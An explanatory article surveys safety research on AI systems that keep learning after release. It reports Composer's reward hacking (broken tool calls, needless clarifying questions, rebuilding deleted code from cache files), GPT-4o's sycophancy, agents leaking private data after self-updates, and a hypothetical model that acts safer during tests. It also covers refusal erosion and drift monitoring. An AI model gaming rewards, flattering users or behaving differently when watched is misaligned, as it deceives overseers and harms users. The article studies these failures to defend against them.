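The largest drop in refusals happened without any training. SE-Agent, a coding system unrelated to SEAgent, saves strategies from past tasks and adds them to the prompts for later ones. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 software problems, then gave it the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen.

| | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
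|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced working malicious code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Solved software problems | 46.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The warning told the model that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide for itself. Adding the warning restored about a quarter of the lost refusals without lowering the score on software problems, though the test had only 50 of them.

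Because the weights stayed the same, the model hadn't forgotten how to refuse. The experiment also doesn't show that the lessons in memory caused the whole drop. The version with memory had a much longer prompt, which repeatedly encouraged it to use strategies from successful tasks. A control with equally long but unrelated text would show how much of the effect came from the lessons.

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal from its memory. In another experiment, the researchers gave seven models records of past customer interactions and their satisfaction scores. With these records, a service agent might respond to a question about the exchange policy by issuing a refund, because refunds had earned high scores. In one run of 40 cases, GPT-5 made such an inappropriate choice in 14 and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 39. Without memory, none of the models did so.

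The researchers wrote those records to favour bad choices, so the experiment shows what biased memories can do but not how often agents acquire them. When the agent built up its own memory in a simulation, its safety stayed stable for 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

The tool experiments mostly measured security mistakes. An agent might write a tool to unpack an archive and later use it on a malicious archive that writes files outside the intended folder. Across eight models and 25 such pairs of tasks, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The experiment did not compare these agents with ones that wrote new code each time, so the mistakes may come from careless programming in general rather than from reusing tools.

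In a related test, agents had to turn public software projects containing hidden malicious code into tools. The best model refused 7.3% of the time, or 69.0% when the prompt told it to check whether the project was safe. The models were poor at refusing these projects from the start, so the test shows a danger for self-improving agents but doesn't show that self-improvement made them less safe.

For workflows, the researchers used AFlow, a program that searches for the best-scoring sequence of steps for a task. The winning design had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each programming question three times and then choose one answer. It raised the coding score from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

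Simple arithmetic could explain most of this drop. Suppose the model refuses each attempt with a probability of 36.3%, and the final step prefers any answer with code to a refusal. The system then refuses only if all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

That is close to the observed 5.6%, but it assumes the three attempts are independent, and a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again. An instruction to avoid unsafe answers in the final step raised refusals to only 13.1%.

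### SEABench

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each self-improving agent with a copy that can't update itself, to test whether a particular update caused a particular failure. Comparing average scores before and after a change can't show this. The benchmark covers only changes outside the model's weights. In each run, the agent can rewrite either its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills.

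The agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files of email, calendar, financial, health and other records. An agent first does five ordinary tasks, receives feedback, and may update itself. The program then turns updating off and gives both agents five safety tests. The tests check whether the agents reveal private information, carry information or permissions into the wrong setting, present guesses as facts, or act without authorization. There are 48 such sequences, and the researchers ran them with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

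In one sequence, the agent helped with insurance forms and then wrote itself a permanent rule to include full member and group numbers in such work. A later test asked it to tell a friend that the user might be late for dinner, and the prompt specifically asked for insurance numbers and banking details. The agent failed to question whether a dinner message should contain these details, and included the user's insurance numbers, bank account number and balance. The copy without the rule stayed within the safety limits.

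Overall, the self-improving agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, or 43.9%, and the fixed agents failed none. They also completed more of the tasks in those tests, 47.2% compared with 35.7%.

The zero follows from how the researchers selected the tests. They started only with tests that the fixed agent passed, then had a program revise the prompts up to five times to find ones that only the self-improving agent failed. Das and colleagues compare this to red teaming, where testers deliberately look for failures, and say the resulting cases aren't necessarily representative.

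A fairer comparison includes every version of a prompt that the search tried. Across these versions, the self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32.2%, and the fixed agents failed 833, or 24.3%. The eight-point difference is statistically significant, but it could overstate the effect in ordinary use because the search was for prompts that made the self-improving agents fail.

In the selected tests, updates to tools and skills led to failures 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Of the three models, Kimi K2.5 failed most often, at 60.8%, followed by Grok 4.3 at 40.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 30.0%. But Kimi also judged the answers and revised the prompts, so the search may have been especially good at finding Kimi's weaknesses.

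Self-improvement also changed Kimi's written reasoning. The share of cases in which the reasoning stated a safety limit and then overrode it rose from 20.8% to 39.2%. The share in which it identified an unsupported claim fell from 24.6% to 11.2%.

These differences made it possible to monitor the agents. A program that checked Kimi's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by tools, because a faulty tool can do harm even if the reasoning looks harmless. The program needs the model's full reasoning, which some companies don't provide.

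### Keeping refusals during training

When the weights do change, methods for preventing ordinary forgetting can also preserve refusals. Alssum and colleagues tested six such methods on the safety-trained Llama-2-7B.

Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores harmful prompts along with the scores that the safety-trained model gave each possible next token. While the model learns the new task, DER penalizes it if its scores on those prompts change:

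L = L_new + λ · (current scores − stored scores)²

A-GEM uses stored safety examples to find weight changes that would weaken refusals. Suppose training on the new task would raise one weight by 3 and lower another by 1, while training on the safety examples would only raise the second. A-GEM keeps the first change and cancels the second. Refresh Learning replays the safety examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.

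Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on the new training data and stores no safety examples. MagMax merges the safety-trained and fine-tuned models after fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits changes to the weights that matter most for safety.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers after each kind of harmless training, and the score on the new task.

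| Method | Unsafe after mathematics | Mathematics score | Unsafe after film reviews | Film-review score | Unsafe after coding | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
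| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The three methods that stored safety examples kept the rate of unsafe answers below 2%, usually with a small loss in performance on the new task. The number of stored examples was only 5% of the size of the new data, or 250 for mathematics.

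LwF's result is the most informative about why refusals disappear. LwF used the same mathematics examples as ordinary fine-tuning, all of which showed the model answering a request, and added no refusals. Yet the unsafe share was only 2.7%. If seeing answered requests were enough to teach the model to comply with everything, the LwF model should have lost its refusals too, so the result favours forgetting as the explanation. But the LwF model also learned less mathematics than the ordinarily fine-tuned one, so LwF may also have kept it from learning to comply with everything.

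In a harder test, a tenth of the examples in the mathematics data were harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, 76.7% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 16.6% for A-GEM, 2.7% for LwF and 2.3% for DER. When the harmful share was raised to a fifth, the unsafe rate rose to 55.6% for LwF but only to 3.5% for DER.

However, models trained with DER refused too often. In the test with 10% harmful data, they refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

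These experiments used small, older models and a single round of fine-tuning on existing datasets. A self-training loop could replay the same safety examples in every round, but the results don't show whether 250 examples would protect refusals for hundreds of rounds. The tests also used openly harmful requests, similar to those in the stored examples. Replaying refusals of such requests may do little to stop an assistant from including bank details in a message about dinner.

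Developers can also choose new training examples that are less likely to damage refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that change the weights the most, harmed safety the most and pulled the model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

The method needs no safety data. It first removes examples with unusually high or low losses, which leaves about 68% of them. It then calculates the gradient for each remaining example and trains on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median size. It also removes examples with very small gradients, because they teach the model little.

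With Qwen3-4B, selecting 10% of the examples gave an unsafe rate of 2.7% and an average task score of 59.3%. Selecting 40% was worse on both measures, with an unsafe rate of 5.5% and an average task score of 57.1%. The unsafe rate didn't rise steadily with the amount of data, though, since selecting 20% gave 6.0%.

Gradient size could also help explain why reinforcement learning preserved more safety than supervised fine-tuning in the Absolute Zero test. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's current answers, which are already fairly probable under the model and so may produce smaller gradients than the saved answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Measuring the gradients in both kinds of training would test this.

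## Which AI systems in use already keep changing?

Most of the experiments so far used copies of models that no customer depended on. Commercial AI systems also change after release, usually in simpler ways. There are four main kinds of change:

| Kind of change | What changes | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions | Weights | Every few weeks or months | OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o |
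| Frequent retraining on user data | Weights | Every few hours | Cursor's Tab and Composer |
| Saved memory | Stored text outside the model | During use | Claude's notes on earlier chats |
| Learning during use | Weights | While the model is working | Google's Titans, a research design |

### New versions and saved memory

A product's weights most often change when the provider releases a new version. Jain (2025) writes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. Some updates come out under an existing name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, each with new training, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

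Software developers who build on these models may not notice when the version changes either. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Anthropic and Google offer model names that always point to a current version. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times.

Saved memory changes a product without changing the model. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up text in a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Praising the model in a chat has no effect on its weights. Newer products keep such records for much longer. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, launched a workspace called Projects that keeps context over months of work, according to *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*. A model's behaviour can still change while its weights are frozen, and in one of the earlier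 safety experiments, saved strategies sharply reduced refusals.

### Did 2026 bring learning during use?

In 2025, people in the field disagreed about how soon models would learn during use by updating their weights. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

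Google published one possible design, Titans, in December 2024. It adds a small memory module to a larger model. The module updates its weights when it receives surprising input, while the larger model's weights stay fixed.

Research from November 2026 was still at an early stage. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that uses a second language model to turn new events into training material. Synapse raised Gemma 3's accuracy on questions about invented events to 79.1%, compared with 53.7% for a competing method. The researchers hadn't tested whether it could continuously learn real news, and updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong.

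In another experiment, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without ordinary training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. The three smaller models tested either made no edit or damaged themselves. The preprint had not been peer reviewed, and it recommends that a person approve every model that edits itself.

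These results are far from a system that learns on the job and keeps its older abilities. If Douglas meant such a system, his prediction had not clearly come true by late November, though companies may be using methods they haven't announced. On a looser reading, the prediction only requires a product that improves because people use it, and Cursor had already built one in 2025.

### Learning from accepted suggestions

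Cursor first used frequent retraining for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which gave the company a lot of data on which suggestions programmers accepted and rejected.

Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

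0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other details.

This kind of reinforcement learning needs on-policy data, so Cursor had to release each updated model to users before it could calculate the next update. A full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. In that case, most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

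### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the system in March 2026. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Cursor's method trains on real people's responses instead:

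1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts the model's weights.
4. The company tests the new checkpoint for serious losses, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

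One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. This speed keeps the training data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that off-policy training would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

They compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users:

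| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without the starting values, the number of users or the margins of error, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. For example, if the percentages are relative and users kept 80% of edits before, they would now keep 81.8%. Still, the figures measure what people did with the product, which a benchmark score can't measure.

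Jackson and colleagues report no measure of long-term forgetting. Testing each checkpoint before release should catch a sudden collapse like the ones in Lin's experiments, but a slow decline is harder to detect. With a new checkpoint every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, small losses could add up. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed older version, as well as the previous one, would reveal such a decline, but the researchers don't say whether they do this.

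On-policy data probably reduces the risk of forgetting, and so does the steady supply of real coding work, which keeps exercising the skills that Cursor's customers use. Skills that users seldom need, such as refusing a rare but dangerous request, don't get this protection.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Composer produced invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The training program originally discarded every example with an invalid call, so these calls never led to a negative reward.

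If a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call brings no penalty. The program never trained on broken calls, so it didn't reward them directly. But it made ordinary failed attempts less likely, and some of their probability likely shifted to broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. The researchers don't say how they discovered the problem.

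In the second case, Composer asked unnecessary clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a question instead of writing code. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking too many. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The team noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the editing rate.

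Tab's reward also gives zero for showing nothing. This is intentional, because a programmer who is typing may not want a suggestion. But a person who asks Composer to change code does want an edit, so the same incentive causes problems there.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real use makes reward hacking easier to catch, because real users notice when they don't get the help they need, whereas in a simulation cheating just produces a higher score. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must improve the model. That condition is hard to meet, and in both of these cases the reward failed to capture what users wanted and engineers had to find out why.

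### Has Cursor continued the practice?

It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. Its later announcements put more emphasis on training before release. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. During this training, the model sometimes left long passages of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal, so the team added rewards to correct such habits.

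Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its training used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2's. It also used self-distillation from feedback, much as SDPO does. For example, when the model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, the teacher's prompt includes a list of the available tools, and the student learns from the teacher only for that turn.

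The synthetic tasks led to more reward hacking. In one kind of task, Composer 2.5 has to rebuild a feature that another agent has deleted from a program. It once found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. In another task, it decompiled a program file to reconstruct the code it needed. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring tools.

Cursor continued to train on user data. Its *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes a model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The training set included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it showing how people work with code and agents. Cursor released Grok 4.5 as a new version, and neither this announcement nor the one for Composer 2.5 mentions real-time reinforcement learning.

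SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the coding app became Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. Other developers can copy the original approach with the open-source recipe in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*. Users accept or reject code suggestions, the program updates the model from their choices, and an A/B test determines whether the updated model is released.

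### How user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic

Users can also reward behaviour that is bad for them. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In 2016, Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day of launching it, after users got it to post racist messages.

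The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on user feedback.

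| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The scores for each answer stay the same, but increasing the weight on user feedback gives the flattering answer the higher total. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights. It calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report a test that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

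OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but none of the checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept the old weights. The problem took about two days to become clear, and a system on a five-hour training cycle could produce nine new checkpoints in that time.

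In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, long before the results of following bad advice appear. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code, which is a longer-term signal but still covers only part of what makes code good, since a security flaw may go unnoticed for months.

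OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It said its release notes had contained too little information.

### Can outsiders tell which version they are using?

Safety tests apply to a particular version of a model, so people who rely on the results need to know whether they are using that version. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models. None of the 13 provided everything an outsider would need to connect a published safety evaluation to the system in use: exactly which version the company tested, which version is running, and which changes lead to new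 tests or limit the earlier safety claims.

For the audit, the researchers also ran four small tests of live systems and found that behaviour could vary between providers of the same model (DeepSeek V3), between languages, between types of response, and over 30 days. They couldn't identify the causes, because public information didn't tie each system to a specific tested version.

Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar conclusion with a different sample of nine developers and seven hosts. These are some of their results for the developers:

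| Public information | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a date or version | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documented names that fix one exact version | 5 |
| A central list of the version behind each general name | 2 |
| A way to trace a response to the safety evaluation of the exact version behind it | 0 |

Most developers publish safety results, so the main gap is between the safety documents and the live product. Choosing a fixed version helps, but it may not keep everything around the model the same. A company can change a safety filter, the system prompt or the rules that decide which model answers a request without changing the model's weights. Abraham and Bucknall count such a change as a silent update if it materially affects users and the company doesn't disclose it.

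Neither study shows how often companies make undisclosed changes. Both rely on outside evidence, and a company may keep complete records internally. Outsiders also have difficulty checking for themselves because six of the nine developers' terms of service restrict benchmarking or could discourage it by banning some competitive uses.

Outsiders can detect some changes to a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the probabilities some services return with each token. Changing a model's weights tends to shift these probabilities, but they also vary slightly when nothing has changed, so a program has to separate real shifts from noise. A customer can use this method to learn that the model has probably changed, but not whether the new version is still safe.

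## Do safety tests still hold once a system keeps learning?

A safety test covers one checkpoint, the saved version of the weights that the testers ran. Its result applies to a later version only if the changes in between are small in the ways that matter for safety. Users of a frozen model get the same weights that the testers had, so this condition holds. If a model keeps learning, someone has to check the condition again after each change. Evidence that the model has learned its new task well doesn't show that the condition still holds. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that predict the effects of actions, treats adapting a system and renewing its safety claim as separate jobs.

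### How a test result goes out of date

Fazl Barez illustrates the problem with a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026). Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and has limited ability to exploit security flaws. After release, it updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

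Over the next six months, both of the testers' findings go out of date. Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it learns from these conversations to exploit flaws better, although nobody set out to teach it that. Other users object when it refuses a request, saying that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot learns to give way more often, including to people who are lying.

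CodeBot might also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one than in ordinary use. In that case, even a new test would make it look safer than it is.

Barez thinks the leading models are still far from learning continually on a large scale, but parts of the CodeBot story have already happened. In the experiments described earlier, harmless training data weakened models' refusals. Cursor retrained a coding agent on users' responses every few hours, though unlike in the CodeBot story, it ran tests before each release.

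How long a test result stays valid depends on how far the effects of an update spread. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured this by training models for narrow purposes and comparing their answers before and after on about 12,000 multiple-choice and classification questions. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,000 medical questions changed 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of its other answers. Rerunning the unchanged model with the questions grouped differently changed only 0.7% of answers. After the training, 7.7% of the non-medical answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points, so an average score would not have revealed a problem.

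Another update taught the same model to classify science and technology news as business. In the training examples, business was always option C and science and technology was always option D. The model partly learned to prefer the letter C, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 10.5 points. Shuffling the options during training prevented the loss of accuracy, but the update still changed 7.9% of answers to unrelated questions. Predictions of which other answers would change, based on descriptions of what an update was for, were little better than chance.

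*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that passing tests of a model's inputs and outputs cannot guarantee good behaviour after an update, however thoroughly the original version is tested.

### Could a model's values change after release?

Subramani, Arike and colleagues argue that learning after release could change a model's goals and values as well as its skills. They make the case in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of their 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. Their arguments are about possible future systems, and there is little direct evidence so far.

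One possible cause is that developers lose control over how training generalises. A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but afterwards the model learns from whatever work people give it. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people whose jobs change them, such as someone paid by the hour who becomes less honest about how they spend their time. A model that learns from sales work might become manipulative in other work too. This part of the argument has the most experimental support, since the model that learned to prefer the letter C also generalised in a way nobody intended. But that change in behaviour doesn't show that the model had acquired a new goal.

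A model might also change its values by thinking about them. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and it might decide that one of them always comes first. It might also replace several values with a simpler one that seems to cover them all, which the philosopher and AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. People do this when they move from common-sense morality to caring only about total welfare. The result can be admirable, such as concern for animals, or terrible, such as a willingness to kill to end suffering. A model that keeps learning can save its conclusions and act on them later, while a model without memory loses them when the chat ends.

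If many copies of a model share a memory or receive the same weight updates, one copy's conclusions could spread to the rest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread this way, because it gives a copy a reason to pass its values on. In the closest cases so far, some chatbot personas needed human help to spread, and persuaded users to call them up in other chats and to post prompts online that would recreate them.

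Subramani and colleagues accept two good objections to these arguments in *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the series. The first is that an agent may think only about how to reach its goals and never question them. The second is that safety training may give a model values good enough to survive reflection without much change.

Other researchers disagree about how likely a change is. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a survey for the same series, eight of nine respondents expected learning agents to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected this reflection to cause significant goal drift in early "transformative" systems, meaning AI that could do most jobs or work worth over half of all wages. The organisers call it a "fairly low-effort survey", and with so few respondents it mainly shows that safety researchers disagree.

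The danger also depends on how a system learns. Subramani and colleagues think the danger is much greater if updates are unlimited and people can't read them, as with most weight changes. They think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the public, although competition from open models could push them to.

### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers normally teach a model to behave safely near the end of training and then test the result. No later training undoes that work unless the developer or a customer fine-tunes the model again. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage and argue that safety measures lose it when a model keeps learning from users.

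Testing before release would then be less informative. An agent that has worked for months has a long memory in which each event depends on earlier ones. Testers could write an artificial memory of the same length, but they would struggle to reproduce those chains of events.

Some developers filter dangerous information out of a model's pretraining data. This would also protect less if an agent keeps learning, because it could pick up the same information after deployment. A malicious user could teach it one harmless-looking example at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning. One survey respondent pointed out that filtering already matters less for agents that can search the web. Two others said filtering should still have a good influence on the concepts and tendencies a model forms early in training.

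A developer could regain the advantage of doing safety training last by repeating that training. Subramani and colleagues suggest a small amount of "character training", which teaches a model values and a stable personality, before each daily release. Each new version would still need testing.

Subramani and colleagues also see benefits in continual learning. A developer who saw an agent misbehave in an unfamiliar situation could correct it quickly. Monitoring programs could also inspect the agent's written memories, and an agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better, if it was honest. But the researchers caution that methods that teach skills well may not teach values equally well.

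### Why comparison with the last version isn't enough

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each update can lower that rate by up to 0.2 percentage points without anyone noticing. In the worst case, 100 updates would lower it by 20 points, to 79%.

| Updates | Refusal rate | Drop from the previous version | Drop from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | none | none |
| 1 | 98.8% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
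| 6 | 97.8% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 50 | 89.0% | 0.2 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 79.0% | 0.2 points | 20 points |

Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and each update raises that rate by 0.2 percentage points. After 100 updates it complies with 21%, though no version looked noticeably worse than the one before. With an update every five hours, as at Cursor, this would take about three weeks. A rule rejecting any version whose rate is more than one point above the original model's would have stopped the sixth update, if the test measured the rate accurately enough.

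A drop of 0.2 points is easy to miss. With 1,000 test requests and a true refusal rate of 99%, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000) ≈ 0.3 points

Chance alone can therefore hide the drop. A developer would need more than 30,000 separate requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, or perhaps fewer if both versions answered the same requests. A drop of ten points from the original would be obvious with 1,000 requests for each version.

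Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful because it can show which update caused a sudden loss. The original version becomes harder to use as a standard over time, since the developer wants some of its behaviour to change.

Usama and Qadir prove a general version of this result. Suppose the developer declares in advance which kinds of request each update should affect. Each update may still change some share of the decisions outside its own area. The sum of these shares is an upper limit on the share of decisions outside all the declared areas that differ from the original system's. The actual share reaches this limit only if each update changes different decisions and no later update reverses them, so it will often be smaller.

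### What the proposed answers catch, miss and cost

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a changing system safe. None of them covers every kind of failure.

| Proposal | Can catch or prevent | Can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on drift | Gradual change away from the tested version | Rare but serious changes within the limit | Some loss of new learning |
| Tests before each update | Failures the tests cover | New kinds of failure | Testing every version |
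| Logs and rollback | A problem someone has noticed | Unnoticed problems and harm already done | Storage and lost learning |
| Separate stable and adaptable parts | Overwriting of the stable part | Unsafe behaviour learned by the adaptable part | A less flexible system |
| Readable text memory | Openly harmful notes or rules | Harm from notes that look harmless | Weaker learning on some tasks |
| Monitoring of internal mechanisms | Damage that behaviour doesn't yet show | Mechanisms nobody has identified | New research and frequent recalibration |

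**Limits on drift.** Barez suggests automatically retesting a model if it moves too far from its tested state. STABLE's forgetting budget is related, but it limited each update separately.

Usama and Qadir turned the idea into a statistical test. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of that declaration, so that nobody can change it unnoticed. After training, the old and new models answer a random sample of requests from outside the declared area. A program counts the decisions that differ, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

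Suppose the limit is 2%. If the update had changed 2% of these decisions, the chance of seeing no differences in n requests would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 149. The main test needs 451 requests because it works for any limit, including one chosen later. A version for a limit fixed in advance needs 172. With either test, the developer can check the results continuously and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

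None of the updates with ordinary LoRA training met even a 5% limit. Medical, legal and news-filing updates to two models met it after the researchers added a penalty on KL(old‖new), measured on a sample of ordinary prompts. Without the penalty, 19.0% of Qwen's decisions outside the declared areas differed from the original model's after four updates in a row, compared with 4.3% with it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 41.1% and 5.8%. The penalty also reduced Qwen's gain from the medical training, from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

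This kind of limit restricts how many decisions change, regardless of how serious the changes are. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model could go from refusing every harmful request to accepting every one while changing only 0.1% of its decisions. Refusals therefore need a separate test and limit. The method also doesn't yet work for open-ended conversation, where rerunning an unchanged model altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its replies.

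*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update before it is deployed, using both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set that reflects new conditions. It measures drift as the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering or passing the request to a person. This measure would detect a change from refusing to answering but would miss a correct answer that became wrong, so *RADE* also recommends scoring correctness.

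Frequent testing can be very expensive. Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. She also warns that models may adapt to tests they see repeatedly, especially if the test conversations become training data.

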